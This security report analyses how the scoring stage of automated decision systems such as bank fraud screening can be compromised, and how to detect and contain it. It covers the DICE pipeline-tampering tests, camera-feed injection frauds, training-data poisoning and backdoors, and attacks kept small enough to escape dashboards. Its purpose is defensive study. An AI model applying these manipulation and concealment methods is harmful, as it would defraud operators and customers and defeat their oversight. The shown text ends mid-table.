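# Compromise of the scoring component in a staged AI decision system: threat models, detection and containment

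## How a staged decision system produces and uses a score

Banks, lenders, search engines and online marketplaces make many of their decisions in stages. Software collects the facts of a case, a component called the scorer turns them into a score (a number, grade or rank), a fixed decision rule turns the score into an action, and people check some of the actions. Some people have a stake in the score, such as a thief who wants a payment released or a seller who wants a product at the top of the list. Compromise of the scorer means an unauthorised change that makes the score used differ from the score the declared procedure would give. The harm such a change can do depends on what information each later stage receives.

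### From intake to outcome

For example, a bank might screen 100,000 payments a day for fraud. At intake, the system combines each payment order with the bank's existing records on the customer. At extraction, software reduces this information to a short list of facts, such as the amount, the age of the payee's account and whether the customer has used this device before. The scorer receives only that list and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is higher for payments more likely to be fraudulent. The decision rule then compares the number with two fixed thresholds.

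| Score | Action | Payments per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | Block | 100 |
| From 0.60 up to 0.90 | Hold for a human reviewer | 900 |
| Below 0.60 | Release | 99,000 |

The bank and its figures are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Reviewers see 0.9% of the payments, and the score alone determines which ones.

The bank learns the outcome days or weeks later, when a customer reports a payment they never made or a reviewer finds that a suspicious transfer was the deposit on a house. It attaches these outcomes to the old cases as labels and trains the next version of the scorer on them, so a false label can lead to false scores. A released fraud gets a label only if somebody complains, and a blocked payment may never get a reliable one. *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026) recommends checking that a stored outcome answers the same question as the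 scorer, and that it is correct, before reusing it as a label. An outcome can fail either check without any obvious sign. For instance, a record of which team resolved a support ticket may not show which team should have received it.

When the scorer is a language-model service, the chain has more steps, which *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) represents in symbols. An extraction component turns the source *x* into a structured state *s*. Another component uses *s* and the operator's policy *π* to write a question *q*. The model receives *s* and *q* and returns a response *r*. An interpreting component turns *r* into evidence *e*, and a fixed rule turns *e* and *π* into the decision *y*. For the bank, *x* is the raw payment record, *q* might be whether the payment is fraudulent, and *r* is a probability. Tampering with the components around the model can reverse *y* even when *r* is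 a correct answer to the question submitted.

### What a trained model is

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights, which a computer sets by working through past cases. One of the simplest fraud models, logistic regression, fits on two lines:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is 1 if a particular fact about the payment is true and 0 if not. Training sets the weights, the w's, and the starting value, b. Suppose training has produced b = −5 and weights of 3 for a payee new to the customer, 2.5 for an unfamiliar device and 2.4 for an amount far above the customer's usual range. A payment with none of these features has z = −5 and a score of 0.007. A new payee alone raises the score to 0.12. All three features give z = 2.9 and a score of 0.95, so the bank's rule blocks the payment.

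In training, the computer repeatedly compares the model's scores with the known outcomes of old cases and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. The weights then normally stay fixed until the next round of training. An analyst can read the four numbers above and explain any score they produce. This isn't practical for large language models, which have billions of weights, so an operator learns what such a model does mostly by running it on test cases.

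### Thresholds, errors and calibration

A false positive is an alarm on a harmless case, as when a bank blocks an honest customer's payment. A false negative is a harmful case that raises no alarm. Setting the threshold means deciding how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other, and a default value can be badly wrong. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.40 to every faulty case and 0.10 to every sound one. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, while the common default of 0.50 catches none of the faulty cases. In practice, the scores of faulty and sound cases overlap, so lowering the threshold usually catches more faulty cases but also raises more false alarms. This tradeoff is measured by precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful cases that are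 flagged.

Jev, a commercial scoring model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, behaved similarly to that imaginary model in tests. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran it on 116 messages, some of which tried to slip instructions into a language model. At a threshold of 0.5, every message it flagged was a real attempt, but it missed half of the attempts. The ordering of the scores was still nearly perfect, since a randomly chosen attempt had about a 98% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless message. Most of the misses therefore came from where the threshold was set.

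Costs can fix the position. If a wrongful block costs *c*, a missed fraud costs *L*, and the bank can only block or release, then blocking is cheaper whenever the score exceeds c / (c + L). A bank that loses four times as much on a missed fraud as on a wrongful block should therefore block from 0.20 upwards. (Adding human reviewers changes the sum, and so does the number of reviewers the bank can pay.)

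That calculation holds only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the payments it scores at 0.20 are fraudulent, and likewise for other scores. With a calibrated scorer, at least 90 of the bank's 100 daily blocks would stop a fraud, and between 540 and 810 of the 900 payments under review would be fraudulent. Calibration also lets the bank estimate fraud among the payments nobody examines. If the 99,000 released payments score 0.001 on average, about 99 of them are fraudulent.

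Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to tell cases apart. The model that assigns 0.40 and 0.10 is poorly calibrated even though it discriminates perfectly. A model that gives every payment the overall fraud rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which payments to stop.

### The kinds of scorer in use

Statistical fraud and credit models are the oldest kind still in wide use. They take a row of numbers and categories, and most are either logistic regressions like the one above or models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and the lender applies a rule to that estimate to approve the application, decline it or refer it to an underwriter. The model's labels arrive months or years after the loan, and only for applicants who received one.

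Rankers put items such as search results, products or job applicants in order. The decision rule is often a position cutoff, such as the first ten places, so the same score can make the cutoff one day and miss it the next, depending on how the other items score. An error that moves one item up also moves another down.

Language models serve as judges where the case is a piece of text and the standard is hard to put into a formula, such as the quality of an essay or the safety of a chatbot's reply. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of items to judge and C is the context (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples). The judge gives an absolute score for one item, a preference between two, or a ranking of more. A general-purpose language model produces text, so further software has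 to extract the number, and some operators average several runs to reduce randomness. The decision rule acts on the final result of these steps, which depends on the context C as well as the model's weights.

The typed decision services of 2026 return values instead of text. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev describes one such service. The customer's software sends the facts of the case, called the state, with one or more questions, and gets back values that ordinary code can branch on or sort by. Each question asks for a choice from a list, a position on a rubric, or the probability that a statement is true. The company advises customers to split a broad judgement into narrow questions and combine the answers with their own formula, which puts some of the scoring in the customer's code.

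Competitors arrived within weeks. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) announced general availability of OpenAI's API for questions with bounded answers. Willison found in *Release* (2026) that it supports the same three question types and also accepts images. Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare, Google and the database company Snowflake offer decision models too.

Much of the appeal is the low price. Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and nothing for output. Deußer and colleagues' requests averaged 630 tokens and took about a third of a second each. At that length, the bank could score its 100,000 daily payments for about $2.65.

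*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) groups text classifiers, rerankers (models that reorder search results), reward models (which score another model's outputs during its training) and the typed services into one family, because each maps an input directly to a structured decision. Roitman concedes that the field has no agreed taxonomy. The grouping is still useful for security because, in every case, a later stage uses a number without checking it.

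The reliability of the scores varies more than the sales material suggests. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, says that Jev "can't" hallucinate and that it attaches calibrated probabilities to all its answers. The hallucination claim means only that every answer is a valid value of the right type, so a score of 0.05 can be valid in this sense and still be wrong.

The claim about calibration is partly right. Deußer and colleagues sorted Jev's answers into fifteen bins by stated probability and averaged the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. When Jev chose from a list, the average gap was only 2.8 percentage points over 279,925 answers. On single yes/no questions, its probabilities were slightly low, averaging 46.5% when 51.8% of the true answers were yes. When one request asked about many labels, most of them rare, the probabilities were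 far too high, averaging 20.9% against a true rate of 4.1%. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average gap of 4.5 percentage points for a later version, Jev 1.14.

Labelled examples from the operator's own cases can fix some of this. Tuning thresholds on 1,000 examples raised Jev's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.75 in detecting unfair contract terms. Tuning did not help on a set of German consumer clauses, 4.9% of which were legally void, because the scores of void and valid clauses overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. *MedJev* (2026) found that in medicine, too, probabilities from a model with no task-specific training did not reliably match local outcome rates, though a small set of labelled local data could correct them. A bank that keeps such a service's default threshold is using a decision rule that nobody has checked against the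 bank's own payments.

A payment with a middling score, such as 0.65, may have real evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence at all, and a reviewer would want to know which. The two probabilities in Jev's two-way choices must add up to 1, even when the state contains too little to decide on. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, compared Jev's full set of option probabilities with known true distributions and argued that these choices lack a third option, "I don't know". Restoring a share for it raised the median agreement with the true distribution from 0.771 to 0.978.

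### What the reviewers never receive

Operators usually use the score to choose which cases people review. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* documentation suggests using confidence values to send results to automatic action, human review or a fallback. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a manager at Box, a document-management company, on sending insurance certificates to reviewers when confidence is lower.

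Good evidence supports the practice for ordinary mistakes. On a set of customer requests to a bank, with 77 possible categories, Deußer and colleagues measured 79.7% accuracy overall and 96.3% on the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence. The gain is smaller on harder material. On ANLI, a collection of inference problems that people wrote to trip up language models, 13% of the most confident half were still wrong, and the system would act on those errors automatically.

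Suppose a fraudulent payment should score 0.95, but the bank's decision rule receives a score of 0.05. The rule works as designed and releases the money. No reviewer sees the payment, because review starts at 0.60. The day's totals become 99 blocks, 900 reviews and 99,001 releases. Had the score fallen only to 0.75, the payment would have gone to a reviewer, who might have stopped it. Review protects the bank when a score falls in the doubtful range, but an attacker who can set the score has no reason to leave it there. Unless the bank checks released payments in some way that does not depend on the score, it will learn of this fraud when the customer complains.

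## What counts as compromise of the scorer

When the customer complains, the bank learns that a payment with a score of 0.05 was fraudulent, but not why the score was so low. Someone may have altered the fraud model or the data on its way to the model. The thief may have made the payment look ordinary. Or the model may have been wrong, as every model is for some payments. In all four cases, the log shows a low score followed by a release.

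Compromise of the scorer is defined relative to a declared procedure, which is what the operator has committed to doing with each case: which records to consult, which facts to extract, what question to ask, which version of the model to run and how to turn the response into a number. Let D(x) be the score this procedure gives for an original record x, and let u be the score the decision rule receives. The scorer is compromised if and only if u differs from D(x) because of a change that nobody with authority approved.

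Under this definition, neither the accuracy of the score nor the motive for a change matters. A bank that uses D(x) is following its procedure even if D(x) is a bad estimate. An engineer who swaps in a better model without approval has compromised the scorer. The bank chose its thresholds for the old model's scores, and nobody has checked which payments those thresholds stop when the scores come from a new one.

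### Telling the four explanations apart

Suppose the bank has a trusted copy of every component and kept both the original payment record and the list of facts it sent to the model. An investigator can then run the trusted model on that list, rerun the whole procedure from the original record, and compare each result with the logged score.

| Explanation | Trusted scorer on the recorded facts | Trusted procedure from the original record |
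|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the scorer | Different score | Different score |
| An altered component sent the scorer false facts or the wrong question | Same score | Different score |
| The case itself deceived the scorer | Same score | Same score |
| Ordinary error or drift | Same score | Same score |

An attacker can change the scorer without editing its weights. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in devices that connect to the brain, describes attacks on the systems that store, deploy and retrain models. Someone with access to the store where devices fetch their updates could put a different model there. The original file would be intact, but the scores would come from a model the operator never declared.

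False facts can do as much damage even when the model is unaltered. In the logistic regression described earlier, a payment with all three warning signs scores 0.95. If someone alters the extraction software so that it omits the unfamiliar device, the same payment scores 0.599. Review starts at 0.60, so the bank releases the payment, and inspecting the model would not reveal the tampering.

The last two rows of the table are identical. A thief who keeps the amount within the customer's usual range has changed the real facts of the payment, so any faithful copy of the model gives the same lower score. Likewise, hidden instructions in a document that mislead an unaltered language model would also mislead a faithful copy. To tell a crafted submission from an ordinary error, the investigator has to look for signs of design in the case itself, and usually in others like it. One fraud with a low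 score is weak evidence of a problem, since about one in twenty payments that a calibrated model scores at 0.05 will be fraudulent. Drift, in which current cases come to differ from the training data, is visible only across many payments.

Both comparisons depend on the trusted copy. If an attacker poisoned the training data before the bank saved its copy, the copy reproduces the false scores, and the table points wrongly to an honest error. Customers of a hosted model often have no copy and must send the request to the vendor again. Even an honest service may then return something different. When Dong and colleagues sent identical requests to Jev in five rounds, one answer near the 0.5 threshold varied enough to change a result. A small difference close to a threshold is therefore poor evidence of tampering. (Attestation, signed evidence from hardware of which software and model were loaded,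 can help where no trusted copy exists.)

Software faults are an exception to the table's last row. When a coding error at the credit bureau Equifax altered consumers' scores in 2022, a correct rerun would have given different scores, although nobody had attacked the system. The comparison can reveal a discrepancy, but investigators need change records and interviews to establish who caused it and whether they had approval.

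### Correct answers and wrong decisions

The DICE study tests what happens when the scorer is sound and a component next to it is not. Dong and colleagues built small decision systems around Jev, replaced the output of one surrounding component at a time, and left Jev itself alone. In the symbols introduced earlier, with a letter added for each component, their pipeline is:

s = E(x)

q = Q(s, π)

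r ~ J(· | s, q)

e = I(s, q, r)

y = F(e, π)

E, Q and I are the extraction, question-writing and interpreting components, J is Jev, and F is the fixed decision rule. The sign ~ means that Jev may return different responses to the same request. The decision rule uses e as the score and never receives r directly, so an attacker who controls I can change the score after Jev has finished.

The researchers ran each case once cleanly and once with a substitution. They counted an attack as successful only if the clean run reached the correct decision, the altered run reached a wrong decision chosen in advance, and Jev correctly answered the request it received in each run. The last condition keeps Jev's own mistakes out of the count.

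The extraction test used invented records about whether a person was eligible to do something, such as operate a machine. Six called for a refusal. The altered component moved the extracted expiry date up to five days later, so that a lapsed credential looked current. Jev judged correctly from the false dates, and the system granted all six requests. The researchers could try up to five changes per record, so this is the success rate of a short search, and an arbitrary change of date would succeed less often.

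The question test used 12 cases, each from a different subject area and each failing a condition for permission. The altered component asked whether to withhold permission instead of whether to grant it. In 11 cases Jev correctly answered yes, and the rule, which treated yes as approval, approved. In the twelfth Jev wrongly answered no, which the rule treats as refusal, so the case would have been correctly refused despite the attack.

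The interpretation test used 12 records that were eligible at first and became ineligible after an update, such as a suspension. The altered component passed on Jev's answer from before the update. Each answer was genuine and had been correct when Jev gave it. The system granted all 12 requests.

| Altered component | Wrong decisions | Check that stopped every attack | Clean cases the check accepted |
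|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 6 of 6 | Comparison of the extracted facts with the source record | 33 of 36 |
| Question writing | 11 of 12 | Confirmation that yes means approval | 12 of 12 |
| Interpretation | 12 of 12 | Binding of the answer to the current request | 12 of 12 |

Some plausible checks failed. A language-model check of whether the question still expressed the policy passed all 11 reversed questions that had produced wrong approvals, because the policy's conditions were all still there. It also rejected two of the 12 clean questions. In a later set of cases with a blunter denial wording, the same kind of check did reject the reversed questions, so its value seems to depend on phrasing. For the stale answers, the researchers tried confirming that the response was byte for byte what Jev had returned. This check correctly passed all 12, since the responses were authentic and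 the fault was in using them for a later request.

Stale answers would also look like an altered scorer in the two comparisons above, because a trusted copy of Jev, run on the current facts, would give a different answer from the one the rule used. An investigator could tell the two apart only if the operator had also kept Jev's raw responses.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) described the principle behind the failed authenticity check in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the ends of a system. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. Disks, memory, software and the network can each damage the file, so even a perfect network leaves the other risks. They proposed that the receiving program read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short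 number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a real failure at M.I.T., on a network that checked data on every hop between gateways. Application programmers assumed that the network was reliable, but the checks did not cover data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its own memory. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

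Jev's stale answers resemble those files because every check along the way passed and the result was still wrong. Unlike a file, a decision on a new case has no exact original to compare with, so the operator must either derive the correct decision again from the source or verify each connection, as DICE does. Saltzer and colleagues were also concerned with accidental faults, whereas an attacker who controls the receiving end could report a matching checksum. They accepted that checks along the way can improve performance. Those checks also help in an investigation, because a failed end-to-end comparison shows that something broke, but intermediate records are needed to show where.

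DICE is good evidence that these failures are possible, but does not estimate how common they are. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and altered only one component at a time. They kept the source, the policy, Jev and the decision rule out of the attacker's reach, and they don't explain how anyone would gain control of a component. In a follow-up, they made each of the three changes to 36 further cases, with six kinds of rule, and every change led to the wrong decision. But they had picked cases whose decisions could flip, and an AI system reviewed the correct answers without a human adjudicator.

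The evidence that the checks work is weaker than the evidence that the attacks do. Even assuming the six attempts were a random sample, a check that missed none of them could still miss up to 39% of such attacks, at the usual 95% confidence. For 12 attempts, the figure is 22%. All three checks also stopped every attack in the follow-up, but the researchers didn't measure how many clean cases the checks would have rejected there.

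These false rejections could be the main obstacle to comparing facts with their source. Three rejections in 36 is about 8%, and a bank that screened 100,000 payments a day at that rate would reject the facts extracted from about 8,300 sound payments. The bank in the earlier example can review only 900. Dong and colleagues recommend sending such cases to review or extracting the facts again, and only the second is practical for a bank of this size. But the facts in a payment record are much simpler than those in a credential document with later amendments, so the bank's actual rate might be far lower.

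### Updates, thresholds and cameras

A vendor that silently replaces the model behind its service changes the scores all its customers receive. Whether this counts as compromise for a customer depends on what that customer declared. If a bank's procedure names Jev 1.13.0 and the scores come from 1.14, the change is compromise, even if the vendor meant well and the new version is better, because the bank is using scores its procedure would not give and nobody at the bank approved the change. If the procedure says only "the vendor's current model", the bank approved the update in advance, and any shift in its scores is drift.

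The looser declaration saves work but leaves the bank exposed. The bank's approval wouldn't cover an update that an attacker had slipped into the vendor's release, but without a fixed version to compare it with, the bank might never notice. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a similar tactic in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attacker publishes a sound component, waits for people to adopt it and then issues a malicious update. The delay helps because buyers tend to examine a component most closely before they adopt it. ATLAS lists the tactic as one that attackers have used in practice.

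An insider who changes only the thresholds tampers with the decision rule but does not compromise the scorer. Suppose an employee raises both of the bank's thresholds to 1.00. The fraudulent payment still scores 0.95, as the procedure requires, but the bank releases it because that score is now below both thresholds. DICE also excludes attacks on the decision rule from its scope.

The employee could get the same result by inserting a line of code that multiplies every score by 0.6 before the rule receives it. A payment scored at 0.95 then reaches the rule as 0.57, and in practice the bank again releases everything. This time it is compromise, because the score used differs from the declared one. The distinction matters afterwards because the bank's stored scores may now all be false, whereas in the first case they are correct.

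A fraud against a Shanghai tax platform is the hardest of these cases. The platform checked identity by face recognition through a phone's camera. *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏* (Lan, 2021), a report for the *Xinhua Daily Telegraph*, describes a group that bought strangers' identity details and photographs and turned the photographs into moving videos. The group used altered phones that supplied a video in place of the camera's picture. The platform accepted the video as a live person, and the group registered shell companies and issued false invoices.

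ATLAS records the case as an attack on a facial recognition system and says that the two people responsible collected $77 million. That figure seems to be the value of the invoices rather than what the two people earned. Lan puts the invoices' total value, including tax, at a little over 500 million yuan. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converts this to $76.2 million and says only that the group earned "millions of yuan". According to Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, a court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan. The case is well documented, but anyone who cites it for the size of the loss should use the invoice figure and identify it as such.

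There is a decent argument that the scorer was compromised. The declared procedure called for a live picture from the camera, which would have shown a fraudster's face and failed to match. The score used was therefore not the one the procedure would have given, and nobody at the tax office had approved the change.

This argument makes the definition of compromise too broad. The camera was in the attackers' phone, and the tax office never controlled it. If interference with anything on the subject's side counts as compromise, so does every forged payslip in a loan application, because the lender's procedure calls for genuine ones. A more useful definition starts the declared procedure when the operator takes custody of the evidence. The tax office received a video that its sender had prepared, so the case is a crafted submission containing false facts. The face comparison may have worked correctly,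 since the video did show the person whose identity the group had bought.

A second fraud in ATLAS supports drawing the line there. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. He got past the identity company ID.me with forged driving licences that showed him in wigs, and he wore the same wig in each matching selfie. Dozens of claims succeeded, and he received at least $3.4 million. As in Shanghai, the system failed by accepting the evidence as genuine. The face-matching model correctly matched photographs of the same man, so inspecting it would have found nothing wrong.

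An attacker can also deceive the matcher itself. Lan reports that researchers at a company from Tsinghua University's AI institute unlocked 19 phone models in 15 minutes by wearing specially made glasses. The camera worked and the picture was live, but the model matched the wearer to somebody else. This too is a crafted submission, since the researchers changed nothing inside the phones. The remedy is a better model, whereas the tax fraud calls for a better guarantee that the picture comes from a camera.

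That guarantee is still hard to get. In December 2025, SecurityBrief reported on a newer ATLAS case study, which notes that replacing the camera feed also removes protections that rely on trust in the device. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a student in Changsha who used generated face videos to get past payment platforms' checks, which led to the theft of more than 50,000 yuan.

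If the procedure starts at custody, scorers that operators ship inside phone apps are hard to classify. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on such models, cites a study in which researchers altered how apps prepare images for the model. The attack succeeded on about 82% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the model. In another study in the review, researchers altered the models themselves in 54 of 116 apps. If a user tampers with the app on their own phone to improve their own score, the operator is in the same position as the tax office and should treat the result as a crafted submission. If an attacker distributes a tampered app to other people, the scorer is compromised even though it runs on devices the operator doesn't own, because those users' scores no longer come from the declared procedure and neither they nor the operator agreed to the change.

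### Using the boundary in an investigation

The scoring layer therefore runs from the operator's original record to the number that the decision rule receives. Unapproved changes to the extraction, the question, the model, the interpretation or a customer's own formula for combining several answers count as compromise. Corruption of the training data also counts, because the declared procedure includes how the operator builds the model. Threshold changes, crafted submissions and ordinary errors do not count. A vendor's update counts only if the operator had fixed the version.

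How the bank repairs the damage depends on the type of compromise. If someone altered the model, every score since the change is suspect, including those of honest customers, and the bank has to restore the model and score the payments again. If someone altered the extraction software, restoring the model doesn't help, because the stored lists of facts are as unreliable as the scores. The bank has to go back to the original records. A moved threshold is the easiest of these to repair, because the bank can apply the proper thresholds to the scores it already has. After a crafted submission, the bank has nothing to restore. A clean copy of the model will give the next such payment the same low score until the bank retrains it or adds another check.

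The investigator needs the right records to make these distinctions. In the stale-answer test, an audit that checked only the selected request and response accepted all 12 wrong decisions, because the later update to the record appeared in neither. An audit of the full trace, from the original record and policy to the final decision, rejected all 12, though the researchers had to correct a defect in its first version. To investigate the fraud in the same way, the bank would need the original payment order, the extracted facts, the model's version and raw response, and the number that reached the rule. All of these would have to be tied to the same payment and the same version of its record.

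## Who might attack the scorer, and what they can reach

Those records help only if the attacker couldn't alter them too. An employee who maintains the bank's logs can alter them, unlike a thief who only sends payments through the bank. So the bank has to decide whom it is defending against before it decides which records to keep and where. It records that decision in a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach, and which parts of the system the defender assumes it can trust.

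### What a threat model must state

A threat model starts with the asset, the thing the defender wants to protect. For the bank, this includes the score that reaches the decision rule as well as the model file, since the DICE tests produced wrong decisions without altering the model. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security company NCC Group, describes machine-learning models as assets, controls and threat actors. The bank's fraud model is all three: it is worth altering, it protects customers' money, and once altered it can pass false scores to every stage that relies on it. A bank that treats it only as a control will measure how many frauds it catches and may never consider who could change it.

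The American standards institute NIST describes three levels of attacker knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it cases and see the answers. A gray-box attacker has knowledge somewhere in between, and might know which facts the bank extracts from a payment but not the model's weights. NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how well a system would hold up in the worst case.

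Write access, the ability to change something, matters more here than knowledge because compromise is by definition a change. An employee of a hosting company who can read the fraud model's weights can't alter a score with that knowledge alone. Someone who can edit one line of the code that interprets the model's output can alter a score without knowing anything about the model.

Timing covers when the attacker can act and for how long. A worker who tampers with the labels on old cases acts months before the payment this is meant to help. An attacker who changes a score after the model has returned it needs access while the payment is being processed, or has to leave altered code behind. Budget covers money and the number of attempts, such as the five changes per record in the DICE extraction test.

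Every threat model also assumes that something is safe, as the DICE researchers did with the source records. The bank can't avoid such assumptions, since comparing two records is pointless if the attacker may have altered both. But each assumption needs a reason, because an attacker may find a way to make it false.

Suppose the bank pays an outside firm to label disputed payments. A threat model for one dishonest worker there might read as follows. The asset is the score of future payments from one group of accounts, and the worker wants those scores to be low. The worker knows which facts the bank extracts but not the weights. They can change only 200 of the 10,000 labels in a training round, up to three months before the new model goes live. The bank assumes that its training software, its live system and its customers' original complaints are safe. This threat model shows the bank that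 it needs to test how far 200 false labels can move the scores, and that it can check the labels against the complaints.

### The people with a reason and a route

The subject of the decision can write only to their own case. At the bank, the subject is a customer, or a thief who has taken over a customer's account. The thief learns from each attempt by seeing whether the bank releases, holds or blocks the payment. OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange (a free guide to AI security), recommends limiting how often each user can query a model and hiding the model's confidence, since many attacks depend on long series of trials. It lists real-time fraud detection as a possible exception, because the limits could stop the system from doing its job. Payment attempts are still naturally limited, because the thief may lose the account after a blocked one. A thief can also slightly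 influence the next version of the model, because today's payments become training cases.

Data suppliers and annotators have much more influence on the next version. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) notes that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling their own is expensive, and that this exposes them to dishonest suppliers and insiders. Some suppliers can set the labels, while others control only the examples. According to NIST, an attacker who plants a backdoor through data has to corrupt the training examples and later submit a case that contains the trigger. An annotator who never sends payments would therefore need an accomplice to submit that case.

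A model vendor controls the weights, the service and the updates, and its customers can inspect very little of this. The vendor has an obvious commercial reason not to sabotage its product, so the article *Outsourced Intelligence*, published in February 2026, worries more about an outsider who breaks into the vendor's training or delivery process. All the vendor's customers would then receive the altered model as a normal release. A SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a supplier's general controls, may not cover the model's integrity unless the customer asks for it.

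Insiders already have valid accounts and know how the stages fit together, while other attackers have to obtain both. An engineer at the bank might have access to the extraction software, the interpreting code and the thresholds, and perhaps to the logs that would show a change to any of them. Insiders don't need to understand machine learning, and a single change that looks approved can stay in effect for months. Their main disadvantage is that the bank knows who they are.

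An intruder in the infrastructure has no legitimate access and has to get in by ordinary hacking. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that, "assuming cyber access", such attacks are often more practical than the mathematical ones that dominate the research literature. That condition matters because getting access is often the hard part. Once inside, an intruder can reach many parts of the system. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes attackers moving from other systems into model stores and training pipelines.

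These roles overlap. A thief can bribe an employee, and an intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee in the logs. The bank should therefore base its defences on what each account can change, not on how much it trusts the account's owner.

### Four goals, and why a selective attack is hard to see

An attacker's most obvious goal is a better score for themselves or an accomplice, which means a lower fraud score or a higher credit score or ranking. The person who benefits has no reason to complain, so the bank usually learns from the victim that it let a fraudulent transaction through. A lender may not find out until a borrower stops paying, a year or more later.

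An attacker may also want to lower a rival's score. This helps most when places are limited, since pushing a competitor out of the first ten search results makes room for someone else. The rival might notice and complain, but the outcome data may never show the mistake. For example, a lender that rejects a good applicant because an attacker lowered their score never learns that the applicant would have repaid the loan.

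An attacker may instead want to degrade all the scores. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes attackers who gradually reduce a model's performance until its operator loses confidence in it. The operator then spends money on repairs and on doing the work by hand. This might suit an extortionist or a hostile state, but a thief would gain little from it.

Flooding targets the reviewers. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who trigger so many detections that analysts waste time on them. The bank's reviewers can examine 900 payments a day, of which between 540 and 810 are fraudulent if the scores are calibrated. If an attacker added 900 harmless payments a day to the queue, reviewers working in random order would get through half of it and miss between 270 and 405 frauds a day. Those frauds would go through if the bank releases unreviewed payments each evening,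 and honest customers would wait if it keeps holding them. An attacker could fill the queue by making harmless payments that look suspicious, without compromising the scorer. An attacker who controls the scorer could fill it by raising the scores of fewer than 1% of the payments the bank now releases.

The bank would notice a general attack much sooner than a selective one. Suppose someone shuffled the day's scores at random among the 100,000 payments. The totals would stay at 100 blocks, 900 reviews and 99,000 releases, so a dashboard that shows only totals would look normal. But only 0.7% to 1% of payments are fraudulent, so the reviewers would find about six to nine frauds that day instead of at least 540, and would probably raise the alarm by midday.

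Now suppose the attacker lowers the scores of only five fraudulent payments a day, so that the bank releases them instead of blocking them. Blocks fall from about 100 a day to about 95. Even if frauds arrive independently at a steady rate, the daily number of blocks will rise or fall by about 10, so a day with 95 is not unusual. The reviewers see the same 900 payments as before, and the scorer's overall accuracy hardly changes. The only direct evidence is complaints from the five customers, which arrive later, mixed with complaints about frauds the scorer would have missed anyway.

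NIST draws a similar distinction for poisoning. General attacks, which make a model worse on everything, usually show up in standard measures such as precision and recall, whereas targeted attacks change the results for only a few chosen cases. A patient attacker could hide a general attack by degrading the scores slowly enough to look like drift. But each step would do little damage, while a targeted attacker steals a payment with each success.

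In the payment example, the main attackers look like this:

| Attacker | Access | Goal | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief using a customer's account | Contents of their own payments | Release of a stolen payment | The customer's complaint, days or weeks later |
| Saboteur with many accounts | Contents of many payments | Overloaded reviewers | A growing queue of mostly harmless payments |
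| Worker who labels old cases | Labels for the next round of training | Low scores for an accomplice's later payments | Labels that contradict customers' complaints |
| Vendor, or an intruder at the vendor | Weights and updates | Low scores for chosen payments at many banks | Complaints about similar payments at several banks |
| Bank engineer | Extraction or interpreting code | Release of an accomplice's payments | A code change with no matching approval |
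| Intruder at the bank | Servers and stored models | Theft or disruption | An unusual login or an altered file |

The engineer and the intruder can leave signs before any money moves, but only if the bank keeps its change and login records where neither can edit them. The bank can also catch the labelling worker before the new model goes live. In the other rows, the first sign is usually the damage. Some signs also reach different departments, with complaints going to the fraud team and unusual logins to the security team. The Fight Fraud Framework, which MITRE (2026) released in April, gives financial institutions a common vocabulary for what attackers do in both areas.

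### Six scenarios for a grant agency

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives one of the more complete threat models for a single scorer. A public funding agency uses a language model to score research proposals against a rubric, and a human panel makes the final decision. The participants are the applicant, the agency, the model provider and an auditor who hears appeals. Bicakci lists six threats, T1 to T6. The last column applies the definition of compromise given earlier.

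| Threat | What happens | Compromise of the scorer? |
|---|---|---|
| T1, applicant gaming | An applicant who knows the model's habits writes to suit them | No, a crafted submission |
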